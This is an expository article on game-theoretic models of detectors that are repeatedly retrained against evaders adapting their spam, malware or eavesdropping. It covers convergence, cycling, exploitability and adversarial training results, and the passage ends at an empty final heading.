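# Repeated retraining of detectors against adapting evaders: when it converges and when it cycles

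## The repeated game between a detector and its evaders

Spam filters, malware scanners and card-fraud models all rely on a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort incoming items into malicious and benign. The people who send malicious items change them until they pass. The operators then retrain the classifier on what got through, the senders change their items again, and the exchange can go on for years. Researchers in computer security and game theory have modelled this loop mathematically to find out whether it settles or cycles, and which side gains from it. In these models, the detector is the operators together with their software, and the evader is the side that alters malicious items so that they pass as benign.

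### The loop in a spam filter

A mail provider trains a filter on messages already marked as spam or legitimate, and the filter learns that the word "cheap" indicates spam. A spammer notices and writes "che4p" instead. The altered messages reach inboxes and recipients complain. The provider collects and labels the messages, which can take a while, then retrains the filter. Now "che4p" indicates spam too, and the spammer needs another spelling. The misspelling comes from Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, who add that designers often also give the filter new features when they retrain it. Features are the measurable properties of a message used to classify it.

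Real spam followed this course. *"In vivo" spam filtering* (Fawcett, 2003) recorded spellings such as "v.ia.g.ra" and HTML comments in the middle of words, which readers never see but which break a simple word match. Some filters began to strip out the stray punctuation and count it as further evidence of spam. Spammers padded their messages with ordinary English words. In the mid-2000s they moved the whole text into an attached picture. According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), filters then read the text out of the pictures and kept signatures of known ones, spammers covered the pictures with random noise, and researchers trained classifiers on the images' visual features. Image spam then declined. It is debatable whether the filters caused this, because pictures also took spammers more time to produce and more bandwidth to send.

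In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017, first published in 2014), Biggio, Fumera and Roli call this a "reactive" arms race, in which the designer waits for an attack, studies it and updates the classifier. They recommend a "proactive" one, in which the designer simulates likely attacks before deployment, measures the damage and repairs the classifier where the damage is worst. They claim only that this slows evaders, who still get through eventually but need more time, skill and money at each step, so the classifier should last longer between repairs.

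*Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* (2012) offers some early evidence for that in a spam case study, which tested a filter with a built-in game model of the spammer. The researchers trained the filter once, on 1,000 legitimate and 1,000 spam messages, and ran it without retraining on the next four years of mail. It kept performing well with far less retraining than such filters usually need. But the mail dated from 1999 to 2006, so its senders had no chance to adapt to this filter.

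Reactive defences may also be stronger than the contrast suggests. Biggio, Corona and colleagues concede in a footnote that, in certain abstract models, a reactive defence can compete with a proactive one if it learns by a method that minimises regret (roughly, its shortfall against the best fixed model in hindsight). A reactive detector's performance therefore depends on how it reacts, so analysing it requires a more precise description of the loop.

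### Players, moves and payoffs

Biggio and Roli date the research field to 2004, when Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game in *Adversarial Classification*. Their adversary can alter only malicious messages, loses utility with every change, and leaves a message alone when the changes would lose more utility than getting it through would gain. In their experiments, the spammer gained 20 units of utility for each spam message that passed and lost 1 for each added word, so it would add at most 20 words to a message. The filter gained 1 for each correct verdict and lost 1 for each spam message it let through. It lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message it blocked, depending on the experiment.

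On a collection with 481 spam messages, and with the penalty set to 10, a standard filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unmodified and all 481 after the spammer added words. A filter that anticipated those additions missed 93. These results come from a single exchange. When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer and the filter keep responding to each other, the two sides reached no equilibrium, and the filter's average payoff alternated between two values.

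One round of the repeated game runs as follows:

1. The detector deploys a model.
2. The evader chooses a tactic, using whatever it knows about the model, and sends its items.
3. The model passes or blocks each item, and both sides receive their payoffs.
4. The detector obtains the true labels and applies its retraining rule, the fixed procedure that turns past labelled samples into the next model.

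The outcome of step 2 depends heavily on what the evader knows. Biggio, Corona and colleagues list five things it might have: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained model's parameters, and verdicts on items it sends. An evader that knows the parameters can compute its best tactic directly. More realistically, it knows the algorithm and can send test messages, then use the verdicts to train an imitation of the filter to practise on. The detector receives the items and, some time later, their labels. It cannot directly observe the evader's costs or the tactics the evader considered and dropped.

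In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. In a general-sum game, which is the usual case in practice, the two sides' interests conflict but are not exact opposites. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) gives the example of a fraudster who wants to profit from stolen account details, while a mail provider wants to catch spam and block almost no legitimate mail. A detector that assumes a purely hostile opponent will therefore often be too pessimistic. Still, the theory is cleanest for zero-sum games, and they are enough to show most of what can happen when a detector is repeatedly retrained against its evaders.

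### A game with two tactics

The following example and its numbers are invented for illustration. Evaders have two tactics, A and B (for example, misspelled words and image spam). The detector has limited capacity, so it concentrates on one of them. Each entry is the catch rate, the share of malicious items that the detector blocks. The detector blocks the same small share of legitimate mail whichever tactic it concentrates on, so the two sides care only about the catch rate, which the detector's operator wants high and the evaders want low.

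| | Evader uses A | Evader uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector concentrates on A** | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| **Detector concentrates on B** | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Recent experiments give some support to the assumption that a detector specialises. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) trained a detector alongside one kind of simulated evader, froze it, and then trained fresh evaders of three kinds against it. The final miss rate was 0.31 for the kind the detector had trained with and 0.41 and 0.64 for the other two.

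A best response is the choice that does best against the opponent's current choice, assuming the opponent doesn't change it. If the detector concentrates on A, the evader's best response is B, which cuts the catch rate from 0.9 to 0.3. The detector's best response is then to concentrate on B, which raises the catch rate from 0.3 to 0.6. The evader then does best with A, and the detector's best response is to concentrate on A again, as it did at the start.

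No cell of the table, therefore, leaves both sides content. An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side gains by deviating alone, and with pure choices, where each side simply picks A or B, this game has none. It has one once the sides may randomise. Suppose the detector concentrates on A with probability *p*. The catch rate is then

- 0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.7*p* if the evader uses A,
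- 0.3*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) = 0.6 − 0.3*p* if the evader uses B.

The evader will choose whichever option has the lower catch rate. As *p* grows, the first expression rises and the second falls, so the detector's guaranteed catch rate is highest where the two are equal. Setting 0.2 + 0.7*p* = 0.6 − 0.3*p* gives *p* = 0.4 and a catch rate of 0.48. The same reasoning gives the evader's best mix. If it uses A with probability *q*, the detector catches 0.3 + 0.6*q* by concentrating on A and 0.6 − 0.4*q* by concentrating on B. These are equal at *q* = 0.3, where the catch rate is again 0.48.

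So in equilibrium the detector concentrates on A 40% of the time and the evader uses A 30% of the time. The value of the game is 0.48, and a detector that keeps *p* at 0.4 catches 48% whatever the evader does. General-sum games have no such guarantee. Brückner and colleagues show that when a game has several equilibria and the two sides play strategies from different ones, the result can be arbitrarily bad for either side.

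### Who moves first, and what the other side sees

A detector usually has to deploy its filter before spammers respond. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, therefore model the detector as the leader, who commits first, and the sender as the follower, who sees the commitment and plays a best response. If the detector in the example must commit to a pure choice, it should pick A, which yields 0.3, over B, which yields only 0.2. If the evader had to commit first, it would pick B and the detector would get 0.6, twice what it gets by committing first.

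Randomising removes that advantage, because an evader who knows that *p* = 0.4 still can't push the catch rate below 0.48. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022) gives another two-by-two game with the same structure. With pure choices, the payoff depends on who leads, and the payoff at the randomised equilibrium lies between the two pure-choice payoffs.

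Randomising works only if the evader doesn't know which model was drawn, though it may know the probabilities. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) observes that in practice a follower more often sees the leader's actual move than the probabilities behind it. Suppose the provider draws a model each Monday and runs it all week. Spammers can probe it on Monday afternoon and use the right tactic against it until Sunday. The average catch rate then falls to 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.24, which is worse than committing to A openly. To achieve the 0.48 catch rate, the provider has to draw a model afresh for every message.

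If the game is a table of four numbers, a detector can compute the equilibrium and deploy it instead of relying on trial and error. For a real filter, Dalvi and colleagues consider that computation generally intractable, and it would need probabilities that neither side has. The leader's problem is also hard, because every candidate model requires working out the follower's best response to it. Brückner and Scheffer note that even the simplest linear versions of such nested problems belong to a class with no known fast general solution. Work continues on special cases, and *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) treats linear predictors with squared error. Most detectors are simply retrained instead. Brückner and colleagues suggest modelling a detector that keeps updating on the other side's past actions as repeatedly playing the same simultaneous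 game.

The repeated game is a good deal simpler than the arms race it stands for, in at least three respects:

- **New features.** The table never gains a row or a column, whereas Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection*, stress that both sides in malware detection can define features of their own, and *Whetstones* (2026) reports of one defence system that each new evasion technique gave the defenders something more to observe.
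- **Changing costs.** The payoffs stay fixed and known, an assumption that *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) also finds in Brückner and Scheffer's model, where the detector has perfect information about the adversary's costs and options.
- **Many independent evaders.** One player stands for all senders, a simplification that Brückner and colleagues make for email and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) makes for followers in general, so nothing in the game describes spammers who copy one another or who adapt at different speeds.

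### Four retraining rules

The description so far does not specify how the detector turns its past samples into a new model in step 4. Four rules cover most of what the theory has studied, and they differ sharply even on a short record. Suppose the evaders in the example used A for three rounds, then switched to B, and the detector now retrains.

| Retraining rule | What the detector does | Next probability of concentrating on A |
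|---|---|---|
| Newest samples only | Plays a best response to the latest round | 0 |
| All history | Plays a best response to the average of all rounds so far | 1 |
| Small corrective steps | Shifts its current probability slightly towards what would have caught more in the latest round | 0.47, if it was 0.50 |
| Randomised weighting of candidate models | Gives each candidate a weight that grows with its past catches, and draws in proportion to the weights | about 0.86 |

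The first entry follows because the evaders used only B in the latest round. Over the whole history, 75% of their moves were A, and concentrating on A catches more whenever that share exceeds 30%. For the small step, the catch rate against B changes by 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3 per unit of probability moved from B to A, so a step size of 0.1 lowers the probability on A by 0.03. For the weighting rule, a model concentrating on A would have scored 3 × 0.9 + 0.3 = 3.0 over the four rounds, and one concentrating on B would have scored 3 × 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.2. With weights of e^3.0 and e^1.2, a common choice, A gets about 86% of the total.

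Each rule has advantages. Fawcett counted words in the spam of 2002 and found that some, such as "free" and "click", came back intermittently all year, while others, such as "nigeria" and "lagos", surged during a particular scam. Old samples help against the recurring kind but are mostly useless against the other. A detector that trains only on the newest samples discards old samples of both kinds.

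*Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) compares a malware detector that never reacts with one that retrains once on evasive samples and one that goes through repeated rounds of best responses. The repeated version stops when further updates no longer reduce the evasion rate by much. This is a sensible practical stopping rule, but it doesn't prove that the detector and its evaders have reached an equilibrium, because the evasion rate can also stop falling when they are cycling.

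## What it means for an arms race to converge or to cycle

Researchers use "converge" for several outcomes of an arms race, including some in which the detector may never stop changing.

### What can settle

In the two-tactic game, let *p*ₜ be the probability that the detector concentrates on A in round *t*. In equilibrium, that probability is 0.4, the evader uses A 30% of the time, and the catch rate is 0.48. The sequences below are invented.

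| Behaviour | Detector's probability on A, round by round | What settles |
|---|---|---|
| Last-iterate convergence | 0.80, 0.60, 0.50, 0.45, 0.425, … | The deployed model, at 0.4 |
| Time-average convergence | 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, … | The average of all models so far, at 0.4 |
| Convergence of payoffs alone | 0.9, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2, 0.6, … | The catch rate, at 0.48, if the evader keeps using A 30% of the time |
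| Periodic cycle | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … | Only the pattern; the average approaches 0.5 |

Last-iterate convergence is the strictest form of convergence. For any tolerance, however small, there must be a round after which every deployed model stays within that distance of equilibrium. In the table, the distance to 0.4 halves each round.

Time-average convergence requires only that the average (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₜ)/*t* converge. The provider in the table never deploys anything close to 0.4, but two in every five of its models concentrate on A. It can guarantee a catch rate of 0.48 by keeping all its past models and drawing one at random for every message, but the model it runs in any one round is still exploitable. *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2019) gives the similar example of two competing political parties, whose average position may be moderate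 while their actual positions swing between extremes.

Payoffs can converge even when neither the models nor their average does. If an evader uses A exactly 30% of the time, the catch rate is 0.48 whatever the detector does, so the detector's choices can keep changing indefinitely. A flat catch rate is therefore weak evidence that the models have stopped changing.

In a periodic cycle, *p*ₜ₊ₖ = *p*ₜ for some fixed number of rounds *k*, with at least two different models in the sequence. These categories overlap. The time-average sequence in the table is also a cycle, with *k* = 5. The plain alternation between A and B is a cycle too, but its average of 0.5 misses the equilibrium. The standard example of cycling with a correct average is matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization*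 (2014) describes how play in this game circles the equilibrium under a common learning rule, while the time average of play converges to it. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021) constructs a game with periodically changing payoffs in which even the average misses the equilibrium, although the equilibrium never changes. Seasonal scams could plausibly give spam filtering payoffs of this kind.

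### Recurrence, outward spirals and chaos

A process is recurrent if it returns infinitely often to within any chosen distance of its starting point, however small. It need not repeat itself exactly or return at regular intervals. *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves recurrence for a broad family of learning rules in zero-sum games such as the running example, provided both sides adjust continuously.

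In an outward spiral, each circuit takes the two sides further from equilibrium, until some probability reaches 0 or 1. Sanders, Galla and Shapiro (2011) simulated matching pennies between two learners in *Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics*. They found that the motion typically became periodic once a spiral reached those limits, so a spiral may be the early part of a cycle.

Chaos means that tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially. One measure of it is the Lyapunov time, roughly how long a tiny distance between two paths takes to double. Cheung and Piliouras prove that the weighting rule from the previous section is chaotic in zero-sum games when its step size ε is constant. The chaos appears in the running totals of payoffs from which the rule computes its probabilities, and the Lyapunov time is at most on the order of 1/ε². A contest can fail to settle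 without being chaotic. For example, a detector in a regular cycle never settles, but its position is easy to predict many rounds ahead, whereas in a chaotic contest a small error in measuring today's position eventually ruins the forecast.

We cannot tell from a detector's regret against the best fixed model whether the arms race converges or cycles. Mertikopoulos and colleagues point out that convergent, recurrent and chaotic systems can all have equally low regret.

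### Exploitability

Whether or not retraining converges, an operator will want to know how badly a new evader could hurt the current detector. Exploitability measures this as the value of the game minus the detector's payoff against a best-responding evader. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines it as the opponent's best-response payoff minus its equilibrium payoff, which is the same number in a zero-sum game.

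A detector fixed on A has a worst case of 0.3, so its exploitability is 0.48 − 0.3 = 0.18. A detector fixed on B has a worst case of 0.2 and an exploitability of 0.28. If a detector randomises, choosing A with probability *p*, its exploitability is 0.3(*p* − 0.4) when *p* is above 0.4 and 0.7(0.4 − *p*) when it is below. Leaning too far towards B therefore raises exploitability more than twice as much as leaning equally far towards A. If the provider chose at random, with equal probability, between the A and B models that a plain cycle produces, exploitability would be only 0.03, far lower than for either model alone.

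Accuracy against the latest evader can rank detectors in the wrong order. If the evader is still using A, the detector fixed on A catches 90% and the equilibrium detector catches 48%. An operator who compares those figures will pick the detector fixed on A, but its catch rate falls to 30% as soon as the evader responds. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that testing game-playing programs against fixed opponents can reward brittle players that have only learned those opponents' flaws.

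Published exploitability figures are not always comparable, because definitions differ. When the detector concentrates on A and the evader uses B, the evader can't improve, but the detector could gain 0.3 by switching to B. *Modular Discovery* averages the two sides' possible gains, which gives 0.15. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) takes the larger gain, 0.3. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2024) uses the duality gap, which is the sum of the gains and is also 0.3 here. The detector's own exploitability in this state is 0.18.

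Low exploitability doesn't imply that the probabilities are close to equilibrium. In *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) study an "optimistic" version of the weighting rule, which counts the latest round twice, using it as a forecast of the next. They prove that when each side has two options, the smallest duality gap so far shrinks at least about as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds. Yet for any given number of rounds, there are games in which the probabilities stay far from equilibrium throughout. An operator who cares about the catch rate can ignore this distance, but it matters to anyone trying to establish whether the models have converged.

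Nobody can compute the exact best response for a large system. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) notes that the computation is barely feasible for one form of two-player poker with about 10¹⁴ decision points. It instead uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) to train an opponent that approximates the best response. If the trained opponent is weaker than a true best response, the detector will look safer than it is.

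### Telling a cycle from slow convergence and from noise

A catch rate that keeps rising and falling has at least three possible explanations: the contest is cycling, it is converging slowly, or the training is noisy.

Cai and colleagues show that slow convergence can be misleading. In their game, each player has two options, and one player's equilibrium strategy puts nearly all its weight on one of them (99% when the game's parameter δ is 0.01). Two players who both learn by the optimistic weighting rule come close to equilibrium early on. But by then one player has built up a long record in favour of one option and sticks with it for too long, so play overshoots and starts another loop. The loops shrink and the players eventually settle, but the duality gap can still be large after 1/δ rounds. Because δ can be arbitrarily small, no number of rounds fixed in advance is enough to rule out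 slow convergence in every game. It still helps to compare the size of the swings early and late in a run. Shrinking swings suggest convergence, while steady ones show only that the contest hasn't settled yet.

A better test for cycling is to replay old opponents. Researchers who evolve competing populations of programs use a "master tournament", which *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) describes as testing each generation's best individual against the best opponents of all generations. In the running example, a detector that alternates between A and B would score 0.9 and 0.3 against the two kinds of archived evader, then 0.2 and 0.6, then 0.9 and 0.3 again. A detector that was improving would keep its gains against old evaders. An archive contains only tactics that have already appeared, so *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in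 Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) also discusses testing against opponents from separate runs. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) evolved programs for the programming game Core War and tested them against 317 human-written programs.

Noise can make a system that would otherwise converge look as if it is cycling. In Galla (2009), *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning*, two simulated players of rock-paper-scissors gradually forget old payoffs and update their strategies after each batch of moves. With infinitely large batches and enough forgetting, they settle on playing each option a third of the time. With batches of ten moves, they keep oscillating around that point. The moves in each batch differ slightly from the opponent's true probabilities, and this error pushes the player away from equilibrium before the effect of earlier errors has died out. Because the players would otherwise spiral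 inwards, these repeated pushes produce fairly regular waves that don't shrink with time. Sanders and colleagues also found such "quasicycles" in matching pennies, under a rule that converges when each player knows the other's probabilities exactly.

*Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (2011) derives that these swings shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the batch size, the number of samples used in each update. Retraining on four times as many samples should therefore halve the swings if sampling noise causes them, whereas a cycle that exists without noise should stay roughly the same size. This test doesn't cover randomness inside the training procedure, such as random starting values or random exploration. To measure that, a researcher can hold the detector or the evader fixed and retrain the other several times.

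### A learning eavesdropper and a learning detector

*No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping–Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution* (Bagunu, 2026) ran several of these checks on one simulated contest. BB84 lets two parties agree on a secret key by sending quantum particles, usually photons. The sender encodes each bit in one of two ways, chosen at random. An eavesdropper who intercepts a particle has to guess which, and a wrong guess disturbs it. If she intercepts every particle, about 25% of the bits that the two parties compare will disagree. They announce the error rate after each block of 100 particles and normally abort if it reaches about 11%. But real channels also produce errors, so an eavesdropper who intercepts only some particles can make her errors look like ordinary noise. Bagunu's earlier *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Eavesdropping in BB84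 Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) found that a program could learn to do this against the fixed 11% threshold.

In the new study, the detector also learns. It picks an abort threshold between 8% and 12%, and loses as much for a false alarm as it gains for catching an attack. The eavesdropper decides whether to intercept each particle. It receives small rewards for gaining information and for surviving each block, and a large penalty for being caught. Bagunu trained an eavesdropper against the fixed detector, then a learning detector against that frozen eavesdropper, then a fresh eavesdropper against that frozen detector, and so on. Each training run used 10,000 simulated transmissions.

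Bagunu tried three learning rules for the eavesdropper (Q-learning, SARSA and Double Q-learning, which differ in how they estimate the value of an action) and channel noise of 1%, 3% and 5%. Each of the nine combinations ran for five rounds with five random seeds. At the end, the learned detector caught a fresh eavesdropper 15.3% of the time at 1% noise, 52.1% at 3% and 92.5% at 5%, averaged over the learning rules. He calls these figures exploitability, although they are raw detection rates without the value of the game subtracted. Learning contributed little to the high figure at 5%, because the fixed threshold already caught between 91.7% and 97.3% at that noise level.

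Five rounds are too few to judge convergence, so Bagunu extended five of the combinations to twenty rounds. In the table, "swing" is the standard deviation of the detection rate from round to round, in percentage points. The correlation is between one round's detection rate and the next round's. The last column gives the spread among five fresh eavesdroppers, trained with different seeds against the same frozen final detector.

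| Eavesdropper and noise | Swing, rounds 1–10 | Swing, rounds 11–20 | Correlation | Spread, detector frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 1% | 13.4 | 15.8 | −0.02 | 38.6 |
| Double Q-learning, 1% | 30.7 | 30.9 | −0.16 | 23.6 |
| Q-learning, 3% | 26.5 | 26.6 | −0.27 | 25.4 |
| SARSA, 3% | 18.4 | 17.5 | −0.33 | 8.3 |
| Double Q-learning, 3% | 27.5 | 27.0 | −0.32 | 35.5 |

The swings did not decay meaningfully. Short runs can also mislead, as they did for Q-learning at 1% noise. All five of its five-round runs met Bagunu's criterion for having settled (a standard deviation below 5 points over the last three rounds), but the longer runs kept changing.

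It is hard to call this movement a cycle, because retraining the eavesdropper against a frozen detector, as a control, also produced spreads of 8 to 39 points. Bagunu concludes that the round-to-round swings are no larger than the variance of the training procedure. This conclusion is fair for most of the table but doubtful for SARSA, where the spread was less than half the swing. Five eavesdroppers are too few to measure a spread precisely, so the discrepancy may be due to chance.

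In a second control, Bagunu repeatedly retrained the detector against a single frozen eavesdropper. He looked only at situations in which the choice of threshold could change the decision to abort. During the game, between 18% and 39% of those decisions changed from one round to the next. In the control, pairs of retrained detectors disagreed on between 19% and 60% of them. The detector's decisions therefore varied about as much against a fixed eavesdropper as against an adapting one.

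The correlations between successive rounds are the best evidence for some alternation. Strict alternation would push them towards −1, while twenty independent results would give about −0.05 on average. At 3% noise, the correlations were more than two standard errors below −0.05 for all three learning rules, so a good round for the detector tended to precede a worse one. At 1% noise, they did not differ significantly from those expected of independent results. Bagunu also counted how often the detection rate changed direction, and the counts were within the range expected of independent results at both noise levels.

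He suggests that whichever side trained last has a temporary advantage. When he measured that advantage directly at 3% noise, it was positive on average but varied so much that its range included zero. The advantage also can't fully explain the correlations, because the eavesdropper always trained last before he recorded each detection rate. The detectors must also have alternated somewhat between being harder and easier to evade.

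The study therefore supports a narrower claim than its title. The contest did not settle within twenty rounds of alternating retraining, and at 3% noise it had a mild tendency to reverse. This does not establish a regular cycle, and twenty rounds are too few to rule out slow convergence. The results at 1% noise would look much the same if the contest had already settled and noisy training were hiding it. Bagunu leaves open whether the instability would persist with more capable learners or other ways of updating the two sides.

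His practical warning, that one good round isn't enough to certify a detector, holds under any of these explanations. The frozen detector from the Q-learning runs at 1% noise caught the five fresh eavesdroppers at an average rate of 22.9%, with a standard deviation of 38.6 points. With that much variation, a tester who trains only one eavesdropper may get a poor one and overrate the detector. Since exploitability depends on the best response, a careful tester would train several and report the one that does the most damage.

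## Retraining only on the newest evasive samples

A detector that retrains only on the newest samples plays a best response to the evaders' current tactic, provided that the new model fits those samples well enough. If the evaders respond in the same way, the two sides alternate, and the two-tactic game goes through the cycle described earlier:

| Move | Detector concentrates on | Evader uses | Catch rate |
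|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | A | 0.9 |
| 1. Evader switches | A | B | 0.3 |
| 2. Detector retrains | B | B | 0.6 |
| 3. Evader switches | B | A | 0.2 |
| 4. Detector retrains | A | A | 0.9 |

Each retraining looks successful because it raises the catch rate. The first doubles it and the second raises it from 0.2 to 0.9, but after four moves both sides are back where they began. If each state lasts equally long, the average catch rate is 0.5, slightly above the game's value of 0.48. But if the evaders respond almost immediately to each new model, the catch rate is nearly always 0.3 or 0.2, which averages 0.25, and the detector would have done better to stay on A and never retrain.

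### Why the moves never stop

The alternation can stop only at a pure equilibrium, so in a game without one it never stops. If the number of models and tactics is also finite, the two sides must eventually return to an earlier pair of model and tactic, and they then repeat the same moves as long as they break ties the same way each time. A real detector has continuously adjustable weights, so it may never return to exactly the same model, but the alternation still can't stop.

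*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) shows that this problem also occurs outside small tables. In its game, a classifier sorts inputs into two classes, and an adversary can move each input by up to a fixed distance to get it misclassified. The adversary incurs a small penalty, either for each input it moves or for the distance it moves them, so it leaves an input alone if no permitted move would change its classification.

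If the adversary is penalized for each input it moves, its best response is to move every correctly classified input that is close enough to the decision boundary across it. The strips on each side of the boundary then contain only misclassified inputs, however few, so the classifier's best response is to reverse its labels there. This moves the boundary, and the old attack is no longer the best one. If the penalty is instead on distance, the adversary moves inputs only as far as the boundary, but the classifier still reverses its labels in the strips. Pinot and colleagues conclude that no equilibrium exists if both sides are deterministic.

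Randomising helps here as it did in the two-tactic game. Pinot and colleagues show that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better in the worst case. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, their mixture classified 55% of images correctly under an attack adapted to it, compared with 42% for a standard defence. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that when both sides can randomise, the lowest error rate the classifier can guarantee equals the highest the adversary can force. An equilibrium then exists if some randomised classifier achieves that lowest rate. A detector that retrains on the newest samples deploys one deterministic model per round, so it can't use such a mixture.

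### Weights that change sign every round

Alternating best responses can fail to reach a pure equilibrium even when one exists. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a linear classifier under adversarial training, which alternates between finding the most damaging changes to the training samples and updating the model on the changed samples. This amounts to retraining only on the newest evasive samples, with a simulated evader.

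A linear detector multiplies each feature of an item by a weight, adds the results and classifies the item as malicious if the total is positive. In the model, feature *i* has an average of μᵢ among malicious items and −μᵢ among benign ones, and the features are independent within each class. The evader can shift each feature by up to ε. Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, so the evader can shift its class average to zero or beyond. Retraining minimises the detector's average hinge loss (a penalty for items it gets wrong or only narrowly right) plus (λ/2)‖w‖², a penalty on large weights.

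Take a feature with a mean of 0.3 and an evader with a budget of 0.5:

1. The detector starts with a positive weight on the feature. The evader does the most damage by shifting malicious items down by the full 0.5, so their mean becomes 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2.
2. In these samples, a low value of the feature indicates malice. A positive weight would increase the penalty on large weights without reducing the average loss, so the retrained weight is zero or negative.
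3. If the weight is negative, the evader now does the most damage by shifting malicious items up, to a mean of 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8.
4. A high value now indicates malice, and more strongly than it did before anyone interfered. The detector returns to a zero or positive weight, and if it is positive, the evader shifts the mean back to −0.2.

The evader alters fresh items each round, so the shifts don't accumulate. By the same argument, if any non-robust feature has a nonzero weight in one round, its weight in the next round can't have the same sign.

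Forcing a sign reversal is easier in this model than in spam filtering because the adversary shifts both classes. In step 1 it also raises the benign mean, from −0.3 to 0.2, but spammers can't alter other people's legitimate mail. If only the malicious mean moved, to −0.2, it would still be above the benign mean of −0.3, and a detector that could also adjust its threshold would not need to reverse the sign. The evader would need a budget of more than 0.6, the full gap between the two means, to force a reversal.

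Changes of sign don't by themselves rule out convergence, because the weights could shrink towards zero as they alternate. Balcan and colleagues exclude this for data with one strong feature, which matches the true class with probability *p*, and many weak features with positive means below the budget. A slightly simplified form of their condition is

*p* < 1 − [σ/(2*m*) + λ/(4*m*²) + σ/√(2λ)].

Here σ is an upper limit on the features' standard deviations (and at least 1), and *m* measures the combined strength of the features after the shifts that weaken them most. With *n* weak features of mean 0.3 and a budget of 0.5, *m* is at least 0.2√*n*, because a downward shift leaves each mean 0.2 away from zero. If σ = 1, λ = 32 and *n* = 6,000, the right-hand side is about 0.81, so a strong feature that is correct 80% of the time isn't reliable enough to stop the detector from relying on the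 weak ones. The weak features' weights keep changing sign without shrinking toward zero, and the model never converges.

### The equilibrium that retraining misses

This game still has a pure equilibrium. The evader shifts each weak feature by exactly its mean, 0.3 in the example, and leaves the rest of its budget unused. Both classes then average zero on the feature, so it carries no useful information and the detector gives it no weight. Since the detector ignores the feature, no other shift would do more damage. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium has the same detector, with zero weight on all non-robust features.

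Alternating best responses miss this equilibrium because the evader must pick one shift from many that are equally good for it. If the feature's weight isn't zero, the evader's best response is to use its full budget, which overshoots the equilibrium shift. If the weight is zero, the simulated evader doesn't shift the feature, so the mean returns to 0.3 and the feature becomes useful again. Under the conditions for non-convergence, a detector that started with the equilibrium model would therefore move away from it at the next retraining.

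The equilibrium also depends on evasion carrying no penalty. The evader has to keep shifting features that the detector ignores, and it would stop if there were any penalty for doing so. Balcan and colleagues differ on this point from Pinot and colleagues, who assume an adversary that avoids pointless changes and find no deterministic equilibrium. Assuming a penalty is more realistic for spam. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer, for example, lost utility with every word it added.

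Balcan and colleagues have a training method that finds the equilibrium detector. In a linear model, the most damaging shift moves every feature by ε against the sign of its weight. They build this shift into the detector's objective, which becomes the average of max(0, 1 − *y* w·x + ε‖w‖₁) plus the usual penalty on large weights, where *y* is +1 for malicious items and −1 for benign ones, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. A weight of size *v* on the example feature improves the average score by 0.3*v*, but the evader's response lowers it by 0.5*v*, so the best weight is zero. This method accounts for the evader's response to the model about to be deployed, whereas ordinary retraining fits the response to the previous one.

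They compared the two methods on artificial data with 2,000 weak features, each with a mean and a standard deviation of 0.01, and one strong feature that was correct 70% of the time. The budget was 0.02. Ordinary adversarial training classified every unaltered item correctly, but the evader could change every verdict. The anticipating method was 70% accurate on both unaltered and altered items. It avoided the cycle by giving up the weak features, which lowered its accuracy on unaltered items by 30 points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many items evaders alter.

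The second experiment trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten zeros from ones and gave the evader a budget of about a quarter of the range from black to white. After ten rounds, the anticipating method classified about 80% of images robustly, compared with about 20% for ordinary adversarial training. Ordinary training also moved the weights almost three times as far per round. When the budget rose to about three-eighths of the range, the scores fell to about 50% and 0%, respectively, and at half the range both were 0%. The anticipating method needs a formula for the evader's best response. Neural networks have no such formula, and Balcan and colleagues leave open how to extend the method to them.

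### Forgetting old tactics

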